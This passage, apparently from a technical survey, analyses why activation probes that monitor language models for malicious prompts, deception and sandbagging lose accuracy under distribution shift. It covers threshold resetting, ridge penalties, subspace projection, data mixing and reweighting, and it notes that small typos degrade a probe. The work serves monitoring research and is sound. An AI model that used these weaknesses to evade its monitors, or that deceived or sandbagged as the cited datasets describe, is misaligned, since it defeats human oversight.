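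A shift that hardly matters on a balanced test set can overwhelm such a monitor with false alarms. If all scores rise by one standard deviation, the AUROC stays at 0.995, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9%. This increases false alarms from 10,000 to about 92,000 per million requests and lowers precision to 0.1%.

A small group of unusual requests can have a similar effect. Suppose 1% of harmless requests sound harmful, and the monitor flags 35% of these, which is within the range Tsatsos found. This group alone produces about 3,500 false alarms per million requests, so precision can't exceed 2.5% even if the monitor flags no other harmless requests.

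Low precision is tolerable if a flag only triggers a closer check. In the original example, a second classifier would examine about 10,000 requests instead of a million. How much it improves precision depends on which harmless requests the probe flags. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 91% of short attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts, but 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Adding Flash would raise the precision to 73% if the probe's false alarms are like the ordinary prompts, but only to 5.5% if they are like the security questions.

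## What regularisation, projection and varied training data repair

Labelled target data can repair most of the failures in the previous section, but people who run monitors often have little or none. Regularisation, projection and varied training data do not require target labels, though each works against only some causes of failure.

### Resetting the threshold

A new threshold fully repairs a shift that moves every score by the same amount. When harmful requests are rare, setting it requires no labels. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of live traffic has a false-positive rate of almost exactly 1%, because nearly everything it flags is harmless. When the threshold is set from n scores, the relative error in a false-positive rate α is about 1/√(nα). Keeping that error near 10% takes 10,000 scores for a false-positive rate of 1%, and a million for 0.01%.

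A new threshold can't help if the scores of the two classes overlap more than before. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) show this with ordinary typing errors in *Latent Undertow*. They trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message, then added about three small typing errors to each test message. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe detected only 96.7%, less than it had detected at 1% without the errors.

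This small change in AUROC matters because it corresponds to a larger change in detection rate. Under the Gaussian formulas with equal variances, the two AUROCs correspond to SNRs of 4.1 and 3.4, which imply detection rates of 96% and 87% at a 1% false-positive rate.

Changing the features worked here. A typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore appended a short fixed text to a copy of the model's cached computation and applied a probe there, a few tokens further on. This reduced the loss in detection from 12.0 percentage points to 0.6, whereas training the original probe on messages with typos reduced it to 3.7. Averaging over the last 16 tokens also worked when the typos were near the end (a loss of 0.9 points), but less well when every second word had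 a typo (4.5 points).

### The best ridge penalty for a shifted target

A ridge penalty is the natural way to reduce noise in the weights on low-variance directions. In the earlier least-squares example, with 1,000 features and 3,001 training examples, the excess error rose from 0.5σ² to 5.5σ² when 100 low-variance directions became as variable as the rest. Suppose the true rule ignores those directions and is spread evenly over the other 900, and the true score has variance 4σ². The best penalty for the source, λ/n ≈ 0.08, then reduces the excess error on the target to about 0.41σ². The best penalty for the target, 0.10, would give 0.40σ².

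These figures come from a formula derived in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) for the error of ridge regression under any change in the covariance or the true weights. The paper also examines when a penalty tuned on the source is right for the target.

The answer is easiest to see with many more examples than features. Take a direction with source variance s², target variance r and true weight b, and let k = λ/n. Its contribution to the target error is

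r (b²k² + s²σ²/n) / (s² + k)²

The first term in the bracket is the error from shrinking the true weight, and the second is the error from noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = σ²/(nb²), which does not depend on the direction's source or target variance. Directions with small true weights therefore need large penalties. When all directions share one penalty, the target variances determine how much each direction influences the best choice.

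If the true weights are all of similar size, every direction prefers the same penalty:

λ/n = γσ²/|β|²

The target covariance then has no effect on the best penalty, so cross-validation on the source can find it. Patil and colleagues prove this for any γ when β is random and all its directions are equally likely. This result explains why λ/n = 0.4 was best on the source and on both targets in the earlier table on spurious reliance, where γ was 0.4 and σ² and |β| were both 1.

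Even the best ridge penalty can leave a large error. In the 1,000-feature example, if the rule gives the 100 low-variance directions the same weight as the others, the best penalty removes most of the weight on those directions, leaving a target error of 0.78σ².

### When the best penalty is negative

When there are more features than examples, the fitted weights are shrunk somewhat even if the penalty λ is zero. With twice as many features as examples (γ = 2), the training examples span only half of the dimensions, so the shortest weight vector that fits them keeps on average half of each true weight. A negative λ counteracts this by subtracting from the sample eigenvalues before inverting them, which makes the weights larger but also noisier.

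This is worthwhile for squared error if the target varies far more along the true rule than along other directions. When all source variances are 1 and γ is above 1, the best penalty is negative if

βᵀΣ*β > v (|β|² + σ²(γ/(γ − 1))³)

where v is the average target variance. Suppose γ = 2, |β| = 1 and σ² = 0.01, and the target variance is 10 along β and 1 in every other direction. The last column gives the share of target examples for which the predicted score has the wrong sign.

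| Penalty λ/n | Source squared error | Target squared error | Wrong sign on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (best for source) | 0.51 | 2.85 | 10% |
| −0.157 (best for target) | 0.75 | 1.93 | 12% |

The negative penalty reduces squared error on the target by a third, but tuning on the source would not select it, because it increases the error there by almost half. It is also the wrong choice for a classifier, because it reduces squared error by enlarging the weights, which doesn't affect the sign of the score, and adds noise that can change the sign. This agrees with LeJeune and colleagues' result that lower source error always means lower target error in classification when the source variances are equal, as they are here. The result is not guaranteed when the variances are unequal.

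The best penalty can also turn negative when the true weights change. If they double on the target, for example, a negative penalty helps by enlarging the learned weights, provided there is little noise. This holds even when γ is below 1, where the best penalty is never negative under pure covariate shift. Patil and colleagues saw the sign change on real data when they predicted the value of handwritten digits. The best penalty was 1.03 when the test set contained all the digits, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s.

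Patil and colleagues also prove that if the penalty is always optimal for the target, more source data never increases the target error, whatever the shift. Nguyen and colleagues found that more data can do harm, but they used the best penalty for the source, so the harm comes from tuning on the wrong distribution. Patil and colleagues give no method for finding the target's best penalty from data. A labelled validation set from the target would work, and it could be fairly small because the penalty is a single number.

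### Dropping components

Unlike ridge regression, projection can remove a spurious feature entirely, if someone knows which directions to drop. Source accuracy is a poor guide to which directions those are, because dropping a feature that predicts the source label usually lowers source accuracy.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests several ways of choosing the directions. The source data were 231 role-play answers from Llama-3.1-8B, labelled honest or deceptive. One target dataset contained reports by a simulated trader who might conceal insider trading, and another contained examples of sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. The table gives AUROCs for these two targets.

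| Probe | Use of target labels | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, all features | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, 19 components chosen by a language model | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, about 15 components chosen by search | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained, 100 components | To fit weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search started with no components and repeatedly added whichever of the leading 100 most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. The result shows that a probe fitted to source labels can transfer well in the right subspace. The search has no practical advantage, because training directly on the same kind of target labels worked slightly better.

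The language model's selection is more useful because it needed no target data. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the source examples with the highest and lowest values, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to help detect deception elsewhere. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs, including one that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. Keeping these components closed most of the gap on the insider-trading reports but only a quarter of the gap on sandbagging.

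Choosing the same number of components by variance did much worse on both targets. The components that the source probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set of features. On a third target, where the trader is asked to confirm that it used no insider information, the full probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. All these results come from one model and one source dataset.

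Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, build the subspace from separate data. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B to answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each persona and applied PCA to the averages. Probes for real datasets then used only each example's coordinates on the first three components. A second set of personas covered sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts).

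The researchers tested five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, with 84 to 599 training examples each. They built the axes without labels from any of these datasets, although they chose which personas to include. Persona coordinates improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, especially where probes on the raw activations had transferred badly. Some probes did worse on held-out examples from their own dataset, as one would expect if the projection removes features useful only in that dataset.

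Part of the gain may come from fitting fewer weights. With three features and 444 training examples, γ is 0.007, so there is hardly any estimation error. Mahadik and Skapars compare their single-behaviour axes with random one-dimensional subspaces, but this doesn't fully control for the effect of fitting fewer weights when the probe uses three persona components.

The persona axes may also shift. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait differently depending on the persona it is prompted to adopt. Axes built from a few personas may therefore work less well when the model adopts a very different one.

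Not every change of coordinates helps. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested probes for malicious prompts on datasets left out of training. Probes on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for probes on sparse autoencoder features.

### How mixing sources reduces a spurious weight

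Varied training data can reduce the weight on a spurious feature without anyone having to identify that feature. In the core-and-spurious example, which we can call source A, the classes differ by 2 on the core feature and by 4 on the spurious one, both with variance 1. We can add an equal amount of data from a source B, where the classes still differ by 2 on the core feature but do not differ on the spurious one. Half of the examples in each source are positive.

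The positive class has a mean of +2 on the spurious feature in source A and 0 in source B. When the two sources are pooled, its mean is +1 and its variance is 2, the sum of the original variance of 1 and the variance of 1 between the source means. The negative class has the same variance and means of the opposite sign. In the pooled data, the class means therefore differ by 2 on the spurious feature, and the within-class variance is 2.

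With uncorrelated features, each Fisher weight is the class difference divided by the variance. Mixing the sources changes the weights from (2, 4) to (2, 1). On a target where the spurious link is absent, the AUROC rises from 0.74 to

Φ( 2×2 / √(2(2² + 1²)) ) = Φ(1.26) = 0.90

Halving the average class difference would by itself give weights of (2, 2) and an AUROC of 0.84. The rest of the gain comes from the added variance, which makes the feature look unreliable. For any number of equally large sources whose spurious differences have mean m and variance V, the spurious weight is

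m / (1 + V/4)

If every source has the same spurious difference, V is zero and mixing changes nothing. If the differences average to zero, the weight is zero too. When spurious differences vary independently around zero, their average over K sources has a typical size proportional to 1/√K, however large each source is, so the number of sources matters more than the number of examples in each.

The second source can be small and still help, as the table shows for unequal mixtures of A and B.

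| Share of data from source B | Spurious weight (core weight 2) | AUROC, spurious link absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.92 |

Mixing sources can't protect against every target. If the spurious difference reverses to −4, training on the equal mixture gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. That is higher than the 0.03 from training on source A alone, but no better than chance.

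Each source also needs examples of both classes, in proportions similar across sources. Suppose a feature is unrelated to the label within either source, but its mean is g higher in A than in B. If both sources are half positive, the difference between the class means in the pooled data is zero. If A is 90% positive and B is 10% positive, the difference is 0.8g, and the mixture has created a spurious feature. In the extreme case, all the harmful prompts come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, as they did for Wang and colleagues' probes.

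This may be one reason large collections of datasets don't guarantee transfer. David and colleagues combined 29 datasets, and the benign and malicious prompts apparently came mostly from different datasets. With random splits the AUROC was 0.998, but when they held out each dataset in turn it was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe.

Smaller experiments also show gains that depend on how closely the new data resemble the training data. Adding four styles to the training data of Kumar's deception probes improved their performance on unseen styles. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. Probes trained on both trivia and school mathematics usually gave the best or second-best calibrated predictions on related tasks, such as harder mathematics, but had no consistent advantage on unrelated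 tests of general and scientific knowledge.

### Choosing synthetic examples by covariance

When real target examples are scarce, a generative model can supply synthetic ones. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) examines which synthetic examples help most when least squares is trained on a mixture of real target and synthetic data that share the same true weights.

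The paper's main result is that the error depends on the covariance of the synthetic data but not on its mean, provided the real examples make up a fixed share of the data. Suppose the real data have mean μ, whose length grows as √p. Every real example contains μ, so n_t of them determine the weight along that direction with an error variance of about σ²/(n_t|μ|²). Multiplying by |μ|² gives the effect on target predictions, about σ²/n_t, which is negligible.

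Without real examples in the training data, the excess error depends heavily on the real and synthetic means. For example, suppose a model is trained on 1,200 synthetic examples with 600 uncorrelated features of variance 1, and the real and synthetic means both have length 2√600. The excess error is σ² if the two means point in the same direction and 5σ² if they are perpendicular. The additional 4σ² comes from a shift that is the same for every prediction, so in a classifier a new threshold would correct it.

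The best synthetic covariance is proportional to the real one. For training on synthetic data alone, this follows from the trace formula, which makes the error proportional to the average ratio of target variance to source variance. If the synthetic variance is 1.5 times the target variance in half of the directions and 0.5 times in the rest, the average ratio is (1/1.5 + 1/0.5)/2 = 1.33, so the error is a third higher than with matched covariances. Rezaei and colleagues prove that matching is also optimal for mixtures when there are more examples than features and the overall scale of the synthetic data is fixed. With fewer examples than features, they prove it only for a target with equal variance in all directions.

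One method selects synthetic training images one at a time so that the covariance of the selected set stays close to that of the real images. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 200 real images per class was 44.4% accurate. Adding 800 synthetic images per class raised accuracy to 49.4% when they were chosen at random and to 54.0% when they were chosen by this method. Adding 800 real images per class instead gave 61.1%.

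The best competing method reached 52.8%, and the standard deviations were about two points. With images from text-to-image models, matching covariances did only about as well as the best alternatives. It should help against failures caused by added variance, but it does not protect against a spurious feature that the generator reproduces, because the theory assumes that the true weights are the same in both kinds of data.

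### Why reweighting fails in many dimensions

Importance weighting is the textbook remedy for covariate shift. It multiplies each source example's contribution by the density ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

so that examples typical of the target count for more. With the correct ratios, weighted averages over the source equal averages over the target in expectation. This works for a classifier's error rate as well as for its training loss.

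The drawback is that a few examples can receive nearly all the weight. When the weights average 1, n weighted examples are worth only about n/E[w²] unweighted ones. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and the target mean differs from the source mean by a vector m. Then w(x) = exp(m·x − |m|²/2), taking the source mean as zero, and

E[w²] = exp(|m|²)

A shift of 0.1 in one feature gives exp(0.01) ≈ 1.01, which reduces the effective sample size by about 1%. The same shift in each of 1,000 features gives exp(10) ≈ 22,000, so 22,000 labelled examples have an effective sample size of about one.

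Such a shift may do the classifier almost no harm. If the shift's direction is unrelated to m, the scores typically move by about 0.1 standard deviations. Reweighting would then correct a small offset but lose an enormous amount of data.

Importance weighting also fails for the shift that harms least squares most, a rise in variance along a low-variance direction. If a Gaussian feature's variance increases by a factor of v, then E[w²] = 1/√(v(2 − v)) for v < 2 and is infinite for v ≥ 2. By this measure, the effective sample size is zero if the variance doubles in even one direction.

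These calculations assume that the ratios are known exactly, but in practice they must be estimated too. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, prove how many examples are enough to estimate the target average of a bounded quantity to within ε. For two Gaussian distributions that are close to each other, the number is of order p²/ε², or p/ε² if all variances are equal. With 8,192 features, p² is 67 million. For more general distributions, their method discards examples whose estimated ratio exceeds a limit. This controls the variance, but the estimate then ignores parts of the target that the source rarely covers. Weighting cannot correct for parts of the target where the source has no examples.

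Computing importance weights from a few projected coordinates keeps the weights moderate, but the relation between those coordinates and the label may differ between source and target even if the original shift was purely covariate. Even correct weights have little effect on an unpenalised probe that fits every training example.

Label shift is much easier to correct because the ratio depends only on the class. If positives fall from half of the source to 1% of the target, positive examples get a weight of 0.02 and negative ones a weight of 1.98. Then E[w²] = 1.96, so the effective sample size falls by about half, regardless of the number of features.
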